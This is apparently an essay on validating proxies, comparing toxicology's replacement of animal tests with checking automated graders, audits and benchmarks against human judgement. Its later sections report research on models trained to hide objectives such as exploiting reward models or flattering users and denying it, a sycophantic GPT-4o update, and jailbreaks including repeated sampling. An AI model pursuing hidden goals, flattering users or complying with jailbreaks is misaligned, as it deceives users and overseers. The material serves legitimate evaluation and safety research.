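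Human data were scarcer. For a combination that also predicts how strong a sensitiser is, the group had mouse results for 153 chemicals and human results for 60. Still, a small set of results close to the target outcome can show whether the proxy or the larger reference set is wrong when the two disagree. A developer replacing pharmacists with a grader could do the same by having pharmacists label thousands of replies and finding out what customers understood or did in a few hundred of those cases.

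### The dispute over dropping the animal test

Some toxicologists want to stop using animal results as the gold standard. In *Redefining the gold standard*, Madden, Enoch and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have long accepted answers that are easy to obtain in place of the ones they want. A mouse study shows whether a drug works in mice, but researchers want to know whether it works in people. Madden and colleagues cite an estimate that rodent safety tests correctly predict toxicity in humans only 40% to 65% of the time.

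They propose that the gold standard should be a process in which researchers define a specific question and answer it with whatever combination of non-animal methods suits it. They accept that comparison with animal results may work for simple effects such as skin irritation, but consider it unworkable for harm to reproduction or development, where no cell test produces a comparable result. They also describe a proposal by Worth and colleagues to give up the gold standard and aim for "equivalent protection", which means judging a new method partly by whether it leads to the right safety decisions.

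Piersma made this criticism at a 2017 meeting of regulators, scientists and companies in Berlin, described in *Workshop on acceleration of the validation and regulatory acceptance of alternative methods* (Piersma, Burgdorf and colleagues, 2018). He argued that one-to-one comparison with animal studies had held back the use of non-animal methods. Any one cell-based test reproduces only a small part of an animal's biology, so it will always miss some toxic chemicals. He thought it more worthwhile to check whether a set of tests together covers all the biological routes by which chemicals cause the harm in question than to run a long list of chemicals through each test.

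The case against the animal tests is strong, but the proposed replacements also have weaknesses. Researchers who follow Madden and colleagues' process can show that they asked a sensible question and used no animals, but not that their answer is correct. Judging whether protection is equivalent requires knowing which past decisions were right, and many of those decisions relied on animal data. In 2017, the National Academies found considerable disagreement about the quality of gold standards, and even about whether they exist, and concluded that choosing a comparison would take expert judgement.

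AI developers would find it harder than toxicologists to do without a reference. Toxicologists can check a set of tests against a known sequence of biological steps, as they did for skin allergy. Researchers have no equally well-established account of how a language model comes to cause harm, so a developer who stopped comparing automated graders with people would have less evidence from other sources.

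### Experts as the reference for AI

Human judges of AI output also disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare research reports that an automated system had written. To check the grader, they had 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise judge ten pairs of reports, with five people assigned to each pair. The experts saw the reports in random order and did not know which method had produced each one. Two experts who read the same pair preferred the same report 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

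A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)², or 58% when q is 70%. A perfect grader would then agree with an individual expert 70% of the time, and the observed 68% would correspond to a grader that is right 95% of the time.

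But ten pairs are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%. By the same calculation, a grader that is right only 60% of the time would score 54%, and even a perfect grader would score below 80%. Matching the majority on eight of the ten pairs is also weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin would match it on eight or more about 5% of the time. The grader could be nearly perfect or not much better than guessing. The experts were also judging machine learning research, so their answers have little bearing on a grader that looks for dangerous advice.

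A validator has several ways to build a better reference than one expert's opinion. If each expert is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of a panel is wrong less often:

| Number of experts | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 9 | 10% |

Panel members' errors may not be independent. If all nine pharmacists on a panel learned the same outdated dose limit, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like strong evidence. A panel should therefore include people with different training.

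**Adjudicated labels.** The judges label each item alone, then settle their disagreements through discussion or by checking a source such as the medicine's official leaflet. The expert group did something similar with the mouse data. This method works best when the judges set the rules for settling disagreements before they see the grader's scores. The OECD's group left out the roughly 14% of chemicals that had no clear classification, which is reasonable when estimating how a test performs on clear cases. But a pharmacy's chatbot will have to handle unclear questions too, so the validator should keep the items on which the judges still can't agree and report the grader's results on them separately.

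**Measured results.** What people did is the reference closest to the target outcome. The pharmacy could call customers a week later and ask what dose they took. Such data are slow and expensive to collect, and most people who take a slightly wrong dose aren't noticeably harmed, so the validator would need to follow many customers to detect harm. Decisions recorded in ordinary work are cheaper to collect but can be unstable. For example, software maintainers have rejected human-written code on a second review after their projects had already merged it. For mass-casualty attacks, there are almost no results to measure, so expert judgement has to serve as the reference despite its errors.

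### Transcripts and models as reference items

For a grader, labelled transcripts are the nearest equivalent of reference chemicals. If 5% of the chatbot's replies are faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain about 25 faulty ones, and the pharmacists would have to read about 4,000 to find 200. The developer can get more faulty replies by asking the chatbot leading questions or by inserting doses into harmless replies. These failures may be more obvious than natural ones, so the validator should score them separately.

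The set should also vary in severity and type, as a list of chemicals does. It might range from a vague suggestion, such as "take a little more", to an exact dose of a heart drug, and include children's medicines and questions in several languages. Harmless replies that mention numbers, such as the price of a packet, would test whether the grader raises false alarms.

When a test assesses a whole model, for example for a hidden goal, the reference items have to be models rather than transcripts, and the validator needs some with known flaws. Researchers in alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and unwanted behaviour in AI models, have begun to make models with known flaws.

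In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave this higher scores. Four teams who did not know about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

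*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. Validators can run an automated auditor on each model and count how many behaviours it finds, much as validators of alternatives to animal tests use a list of chemicals.

A few dozen models is a small set compared with thousands of transcripts. A chatbot can produce another transcript in seconds and a pharmacist can label it in a few minutes, but to make another reference model, researchers have to train it, confirm that it has the intended flaw and check that the training hasn't damaged it in other ways. They usually start from an existing model, so the resulting models share most of their training and tend to respond to an auditor in similar ways.

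Statisticians have a formula for how much this similarity matters. If n models fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Fifty-six models with 14 behaviours make groups of four. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 22 independent models, and with a correlation of 1 only 14. (The 0.5 is invented for illustration.) If an auditor finds the flaw in about 80% of the models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 89% for 56 independent models, but from about 52% to 92% for 14. If all the models share one original, even the wider interval says nothing about how the auditor would do on a model from another developer.

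Implanted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers choose flaws they can describe in a sentence, and the model has to display them often enough to confirm that the training worked. A short burst of training on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually over months of ordinary training. Auditors also usually know that there is something to find. The method of implanting matters too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors had more success with models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it than with those that had learned it from examples. An auditor's sensitivity to implanted flaws is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of sensitivity to natural ones.

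Clean models are even harder to obtain. A model without an implanted flaw may still have a natural one that nobody has noticed, and an auditor that found it would be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm. The OECD's group faced a similar problem and accepted a chemical as negative only if a laboratory had tested it at a high enough concentration. The AI equivalent would be a model that several skilled teams had spent a fixed number of hours searching without finding the flaw in question.

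Earlier models with a known record in public use can supply some natural flaws. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users excessively. A validator could run a new test for flattery on that version and the ones before and after it, with the names hidden. Public use reveals only the flaws that people notice and report, so such models are more useful as examples of a flaw than as examples of its absence. Developers would have to keep withdrawn versions available to validators, much as suppliers keep stocks of reference chemicals.

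## Measuring how well the proxy predicts the reference result

After obtaining the reference results, the validator runs the proxy on the same items and counts how many results agree. ECVAM's validation of skin irritation tests, which began in 2003, is a well-documented example of how toxicologists do this and how much error they accept.

### The skin irritation study

*ECVAM International Validation Study on In Vitro Tests for Acute Skin Irritation* (Spielmann, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2007) describes three candidates to replace the rabbit test: two human skin models, EPISKIN and EpiDerm, and a test that used mouse skin. In an earlier trial with 20 chemicals, all three had given repeatable results but predicted irritation poorly. Their developers used those 20 chemicals to improve the tests, so the validation had to begin with new ones.

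One laboratory per test first tested 20 new chemicals labelled only with code numbers. Nine of them were irritants. EPISKIN detected six and EpiDerm five, and each wrongly flagged one of the 11 harmless chemicals. The study's managers dropped the mouse-skin test but kept EPISKIN and EpiDerm, because nearly all of these two tests' errors involved chemicals close to the border between irritant and harmless.

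Three laboratories then ran each remaining test on 58 coded chemicals. According to the rabbit test, 25 were irritants and 33 were not. Technicians put each chemical on the tissue for 15 minutes, waited 42 hours and measured cell survival, with a cut-off of 50%. ECVAM's *Statement on the Validity of In-Vitro Tests for Skin Irritation* (2007) gives the results as percentages. For EPISKIN, they correspond to these counts, with each chemical counted once per laboratory:

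| | Irritant to rabbits | Harmless to rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| EPISKIN positive | 56 (true positives) | 19 (false positives) |
| EPISKIN negative | 19 (false negatives) | 80 (true negatives) |
| Total | 75 | 99 |

Five measures summarise such a table:

- Sensitivity is the share of irritants that the test detects, here 56 of 75, or 74.7%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless chemicals that the test clears, 80 of 99, or 80.8%.
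- Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, 136 of 174, or 78.2%.
- Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 77.7%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, 56 of 75, or 74.7%. (It equals the sensitivity here only because EPISKIN happened to make 19 errors of each kind.)

ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed EPISKIN as a full replacement for the rabbit test in deciding whether a chemical needs an irritant label, although EPISKIN had missed a quarter of the irritants. Rabbit results near the threshold for the label are unreliable, so some of those misses may have been errors in the rabbit test.

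When more than half the cells survived, the laboratories also measured how much interleukin-1α, a protein involved in inflammation, the tissue had released. This second measurement caught more irritants, raising EPISKIN's sensitivity to 90.7% while lowering its specificity only to 78.8%. The improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers used the validation results to refine the rule for interpreting the protein measurement. ECVAM called the measurement a useful addition but based its endorsement on cell survival alone.

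A later study, *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model*, may have the same weakness. Four laboratories ran a skin allergy test on 20 coded substances and obtained a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 88.9%. Those figures come from a modified prediction model that did substantially better than the original, and the researchers may have chosen the modification after seeing the results.

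EpiDerm had a sensitivity of 57.3% and a specificity of 83.8% in the skin irritation study. The committee accepted its positive results, reasoning that its high specificity made it reliable at identifying irritants, but warned that negative results might need further testing. EpiDerm's percentages correspond to 43 true positives and 16 false ones, so 73% of its positives were correct. This was slightly below EPISKIN's 75%, because EpiDerm raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer irritants. The warning about negatives was justified, since EpiDerm missed 43% of the irritants. Its developers later extended the exposure to 60 minutes, and the revised test went through another validation study.

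The 174 results for each test are not independent, because all three laboratories tested the same chemicals. If the 75 results for irritants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for EPISKIN's sensitivity would run from about 63% to 84%. If the laboratories always agreed, there would be only 25 independent results, and the interval would run from about 55% to 91%. Testing different chemicals can also change the measured sensitivity. On the chemicals in the *ChemSkin Reference Chemical Database*, EPISKIN's sensitivity was 97.1%. That list may contain fewer borderline chemicals or define irritants differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that the test had improved.

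### Why most alarms can be false

For a grader, a positive result means that it flags a reply as a failure. Suppose that the pharmacy's chatbot gives forbidden dosing advice in 1% of its replies, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, both well above EPISKIN's. Out of 10,000 replies, it would sort them as follows:

| | Faulty replies | Harmless replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
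| Grader flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Grader passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. The grader flags 5% of harmless replies, but there are 99 harmless replies for every faulty one. For half the alarms to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

AI researchers usually call the positive predictive value "precision", and they often measure it on a test set with many failures. If half the test replies were faulty, 95% of this grader's alarms would be correct. Its precision would be much lower in use, where faulty replies are rarer, even if it judged both faulty and sound replies as accurately as it did in the test.

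As with the list of skin sensitisers, accuracy is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. The grader classifies 95% of the 10,000 replies correctly, but a program that passed every reply would classify 99% correctly. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the grader higher, at 92.5% compared with 50% for the program.

Used as a screen, the grader would still cut the number of replies the pharmacists have to read from 10,000 to 585, and those 585 would include 90 of the 100 failures. But the developer can't report the share of flagged replies, 5.85%, as the chatbot's failure rate, because it is almost six times the true rate of 1%.

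### Correcting a measured failure rate

If the validator knows the grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), the true failure rate p can be recovered. The grader flags a share Se of the faulty replies and a share 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. If the grader above flags 8% of another chatbot's replies, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03 / 0.85, which is about 3.5%.

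This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the specificity. Suppose the validator measured specificity on 200 harmless replies and the grader cleared 190 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the specificity is then about 91% to 97.6%. The corrected failure rate is 6.4% at the upper end of that interval and below zero at the lower end, where false alarms alone would exceed the 8% observed. With 2,000 harmless replies, the corrected rate would lie between roughly 2% and 5%. A developer who wants to measure rare failures therefore needs a large set of harmless reference items as well as enough faulty ones.

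### When the grader's errors reverse a ranking

The formula also assumes that the grader has the same error rate in use as in validation. This assumption often fails when a developer compares two models. In the next example, the grader misses many of model B's failures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 14% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 95% | 60% |
| Grader's specificity | 98% | 98% |
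| Failures flagged, as a share of all replies | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Harmless replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Failure rate the grader reports | 11.3% | 10.1% |

The grader makes the worse model look better. Applying the same correction to both models doesn't change their order. With the average sensitivity of 77.5%, for example, the corrected rates would be 12.3% for A and 10.8% for B. The validator therefore has to measure the grader's errors on each model separately.

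Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this argument about attack success rates, which red-teamers use to compare the safety of models and the power of attacks. In their example, two models each give a harmful response half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but it reports attack success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70% on the first model, compared with 76% and 84% on the second. A grader can therefore be equally accurate on two models while raising more false alarms on one and missing more harmful responses on the other.

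Researchers have seen such differences in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which graders often mistakenly marked one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Grading errors can also depend on the type of attack. Some attacks add a meaningless string of characters to a request, and the model may reply with confused text that is useless to an attacker but that a grader counts as a success.

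They recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model and each kind of attack, which takes a lot of human labour. With ten models, five kinds of attack and 200 responses for each combination, the validator would need 10,000 human labels.

A cheaper method is to correct the failure rate directly. The grader scores 10,000 of model B's replies, and pharmacists label a random 500 of them. If the pharmacists find a failure rate 3.9 percentage points higher than the grader's on those 500, the developer adds 3.9 points to the grader's overall rate of 10.1%. The corrected rate is 14%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, compared with about 3 points from the pharmacists' labels alone. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It doesn't require estimates of sensitivity or specificity, and repeating it for each model removes the bias that arises when the grader's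 error rates differ between models. But it corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which replies the grader got wrong.

### When attack success rates measure different things

Some comparisons would be meaningless even with a perfect grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for comparing attack success rates. "Measurement validity" means that each reported rate validly measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate, which unequal grader errors can prevent. "Conceptual coherence" means that it makes sense to compare those quantities. They liken violations of coherence to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one.

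One published comparison of two jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, made this kind of mistake. The researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own technique and 31% for an older one. But they generated 392 responses per request with their own technique and used an automated scorer to pick the most promising, while they generated only one response per request with the older technique. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 attempts is about 98%.

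Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition alone works as a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, with a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one response as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the most successful of 17 jailbreaks on the same model. The graders weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little, but that jailbreak may have been hardly more effective than repeating the unaltered request.

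The choice of requests can also make a measurement invalid. The same 160 requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without harming anyone. Chouldechova and colleagues also judged that, of the ten requests labelled as prohibited political activity, only one would clearly violate the provider's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety, however well the grader recognises compliance.

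These conditions matter only when comparing numbers. A red team that finds one reproducible way to extract dangerous advice has found a real problem, whatever the method's success rate. But a developer who uses success rates to decide which model is safe enough to release needs both conditions to hold. The developer must also set the number of attempts, the requests and the definition of success before testing either model.

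### Published validations of graders

AI researchers do check their graders against people, but their reports often leave out figures that a toxicologist would expect.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested three models on 60 harmful requests, each in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and in four versions with different time frames. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 1,440 responses, and two experts checked 270 of them. Said and Sani report a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%.

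The study's published false positive and false negative rates are shares of all 270 responses, so they are not one minus the specificity and one minus the sensitivity. The grader wrongly flagged ten responses and missed 26 violations, and 10/270 and 26/270 give exactly the published percentages. The study also reports that 94.4% of the grader's "unsafe" labels were correct, which implies that the experts found about 194 unsafe responses and 76 safe ones. Dividing each error count by the size of its own class gives a false negative rate of 26/194 and a false positive rate of 10/76, both about 13%. The grader therefore wrongly flagged safe responses at more than three times the published rate.

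The recalculation affects the main results. Said and Sani regard their attack success rates as lower bounds, because the grader missed more violations than it invented. It did so only because the sample contained far more unsafe responses than safe ones. With errors of about 13% in both directions, measured rates above 50% are too low and those below 50% are too high. Correcting the overall success rate of 64.8% raises it to about 70%, as they expected. For requests set in the future, however, the correction lowers the rate from 42.8% to about 40%, and for requests set in the past, it raises the rate from 84.4% to about 97%. (This assumes that the grader made errors equally often in all the versions, which the study doesn't establish.)

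Said and Sani also checked for favouritism, since the grader and one of the tested models, Gemini 3 Pro, both came from Google. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o regrade 150 responses. Both graders gave Claude 4.5 Opus a 40% safety rate, but the Google grader rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated only 18% of them safe. If the 150 responses were divided equally among the three models, that gap is four responses, too few to demonstrate favouritism. Favouritism wouldn't have changed the ranking anyway, because Gemini 3 Pro came last even with the Google grader.

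*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for harmful requests that get past a language model or its reward model, and then retrains both. Three security researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with the grader on every response it had labelled safe and on 96% of those it had labelled unsafe. Each percentage is a share of the responses given one label by the grader, so these figures are predictive values and will change with the number of harmful responses.

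That matters because the search found weaknesses in 63.5% of attempts before the retraining and 4.3% afterwards. Liang and colleagues don't state how many of the 100 responses the grader had called unsafe. If it was half, two of the 50 alarms were false, and the grader had flagged two of the 52 safe responses, or 3.8%. A grader with that error rate would flag 3.8% of responses from a model that never responded harmfully, so false alarms might account for most of the 4.3%. The comparison is approximate because the 4.3% also includes failures of the reward model. Still, Liang and colleagues describe the remaining cases as often nuanced or ambiguous, which makes grading errors more likely. People would have to recheck those cases to find out how many were real weaknesses.

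### The limits of kappa

Many validations summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If they agree on a share Po of the items and would be expected to agree on a share Pe by chance, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The program that passes every reply would have a kappa of 0 despite its 99% accuracy. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. The grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a kappa of 0.85 when half the replies in the test set are faulty, but only 0.25 when 1% are. Researchers commonly describe ranges of kappa as "substantial" or "near-perfect" agreement, but these labels partly reflect how common failures are in the test set.

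Kappa also treats misses and false alarms alike. *SynChain* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on AI agents that operate computers, and used a language model as the grader to decide whether each attack had worked. People who did not know the grader's verdicts reviewed 100 records of what the agents had done. They confirmed 32 successful attacks, all of which the grader had caught, and found four false alarms among the other 68 records, which gave a kappa of 0.911. Kappa would have been the same if the grader had instead missed four of 36 successful attacks and raised no false alarms. For a safety test, missing one successful attack in nine is much worse than raising a few false alarms.

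A validation report also has to make clear whose agreement kappa measures. Said and Sani give a kappa of 0.692 between their two experts. However, one set of counts that fits their published percentages gives the same kappa between the grader and the experts, so the figure may describe the grader instead. The report should include the four counts of the two-by-two table so that readers can calculate all these measures themselves.

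### How much a small sample can establish

Zhang and colleagues' grader missed none of the 32 successful attacks, but it may still miss some. A grader that misses 9% of attacks would catch 32 in a row about 5% of the time, so this result rules out only miss rates above about 9% with 95% confidence (or above about 11% with a two-sided interval). To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the validator would need the grader to catch about 300 successful attacks without a miss.

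Zhang and colleagues also applied McNemar's test, which checks whether disagreements fall more often in one direction than in the other. They got p = 0.125 and interpreted it as no evidence of a systematic difference. But all four disagreements were in the same direction, and 0.125 is the lowest p-value that four disagreements can produce. At least six would be needed to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test could not have detected a bias.

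When failures are rare, random sampling is unlikely to find the ones the grader missed. In the pharmacy example, the grader passes 9,415 replies, of which ten are faulty. If pharmacists check 500 of those 9,415 at random, they will most likely find no faulty ones. Finding none would still be consistent with about 56 faulty replies among the 9,415, and so with a sensitivity as low as 62%. Checking only the flagged replies is even less informative, because it finds false alarms but no misses. The validator therefore needs a separate set of known failures.

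The problem is worse when each item is a whole model. Suppose an automated test correctly classifies 18 of 20 models as safe or unsafe. Its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the validator would need about 140 models, and more if many of them are closely related. Sensitivity is even harder to measure because it depends only on the unsafe models. If five of the 20 are unsafe and the test detects all five, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 48% to 100%.

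In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested only three models on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The official examiners marked the models' judgments, giving GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a Polish model, 8. The pass mark was 50. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the judgments using criteria from the examiners' own documentation, and found that its assessments often diverged from the examiners'. This is evidence that detailed marking criteria don't guarantee agreement with experts. But three judgments are too few to estimate how often GPT-4o marks wrongly, and since all three failed, they provide no evidence on whether it would recognise one that deserved to pass.

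### Testing whether a grader can replace a human judge

A validator may also want to know whether the grader does as well as the person it would replace. If several pharmacists have labelled the same replies, the validator can leave out one pharmacist at a time and check whether the grader or that pharmacist agrees more often with the others. The grader is a plausible replacement if it does about as well as most of the pharmacists.

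Suppose the acceptance criterion allows the grader to be up to five percentage points worse than the pharmacist it is compared with. On 100 replies, the grader matches the other pharmacists' consensus in 12 cases where this pharmacist doesn't, and the pharmacist matches it in eight cases where the grader doesn't. The grader is four points ahead, but at 95% confidence it could still be about three points worse. That is within the five-point limit, so the grader passes, although the test hasn't shown that it is better. This standard is looser than the OECD's for replacement tests.

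Such a test can give an absurd result when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of the replies are faulty, and each pharmacist catches 80% of the faulty ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, two pharmacists will agree on about 90% of the replies. A program that passes every reply will agree with each pharmacist on about 94%, so it would outscore everyone on the panel without catching any faulty replies. The validator can prevent this by also requiring a minimum sensitivity, or by running the comparison separately on the faulty and the harmless replies.

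## Four studies that compared automated scores with human outcomes

Comparing a grader with human judges doesn't show whether its score predicts what happens when people use the system. Four studies published in 2026 provide some evidence on this. Each includes an automated score of the kind that developers use as a proxy, and also measures something closer to the target outcome. None was a validation study in the toxicologists' sense, and none reports an acceptance criterion for the automated score.

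### Automated tests and the people who maintain the code

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change fixes the problem. In an actual project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code. In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would merge changes that pass the tests.

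METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

The second review of merged code shows how repeatable the reference is, much as a second Draize test does for an eye irritant. METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The automated score was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score after this adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and 34.9 points higher without it. Together, the two gaps imply that on average about 58% of the changes passed the tests and that the maintainers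 would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from 47 changes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they mistakenly accepted 10% of the bad changes, only about 22% of the models' changes would really be acceptable, and the gap would be about 36 points. Researchers could measure that kind of error by also resubmitting changes that the projects had rejected for good reasons.

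METR assumed that the maintainers would reject changes that had failed the tests, so they did not review most of them. To check this, METR had them review 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for one problem out of 27, or 3.7%. METR calls this the false negative rate, but it is a share of the rejected changes, not of the acceptable ones. Combined with the averages above, it implies that the tests pass roughly 94% of the changes a maintainer would accept (sensitivity) but fail only about 54% of those a maintainer would reject (specificity). Some of the maintainers' rejections will be mistakes. The sensitivity is also uncertain. METR did not choose the 31 changes at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would lower the sensitivity to about 74%.

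Many of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR found a similar gap when it relaxed the standard and counted a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

The study is strong evidence against reading a SWE-bench score as the share of real problems that a model can solve unaided. The models may still be capable of writing acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

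The benchmark may be unreliable for ranking models too. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. Based on the tests, GPT-5 came second of the five models, at 39 minutes. Based on the maintainers' judgments, its estimate was two minutes, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the tasks are of similar length.

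The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automated ones.

### Exam scores and people seeking medical advice

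A maintainer still judges the output, not its effect on a user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what users concluded after consulting a model. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

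The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health service website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to each model 600 times.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate.

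The scoring may partly explain the 60-point gap for conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that lists more conditions has more chances of a match than users, who named only 1.33 on average. The question about care allowed only one answer, so its gap of at least 12 points is a fairer comparison.

The transcripts show where the information was lost.

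| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in the user's answer (average, 95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The models did worse in conversation partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Two users described almost the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

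Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A different model performs best in each row of the table. A developer who tested the models without users would have chosen Llama 3, although people using it did no better than people using GPT-4o. The differences in the lower two rows are small compared with their margins of error, so the study does not show that the ranking reverses, but it also gives no reason to rely on the ranking in the first row.

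Bean and colleagues tested two cheaper substitutes for the human study. The first was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' MedQA scores were higher than their users' results in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

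Noise may explain some of the missing correlation. For example, only six questions were about tinnitus, so a single question moved that score by 17 points. The comparison was also mostly between scenarios, because there were only three models. It therefore suggests that exam scores don't predict which medical problems people will handle well, but it is weaker evidence that they don't predict which model will help people most.

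The other substitute was a simulated user. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use everyday language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. It consulted each model ten times per scenario. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Ten such patients provide hardly more information than one. When simulated patients consulting GPT-4o did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real users did only about three points better. The relationship was no stronger for the other two models, and the margins of error were at least as large as the estimates. The researchers found no relationship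 between how well simulated patients and real users named conditions.

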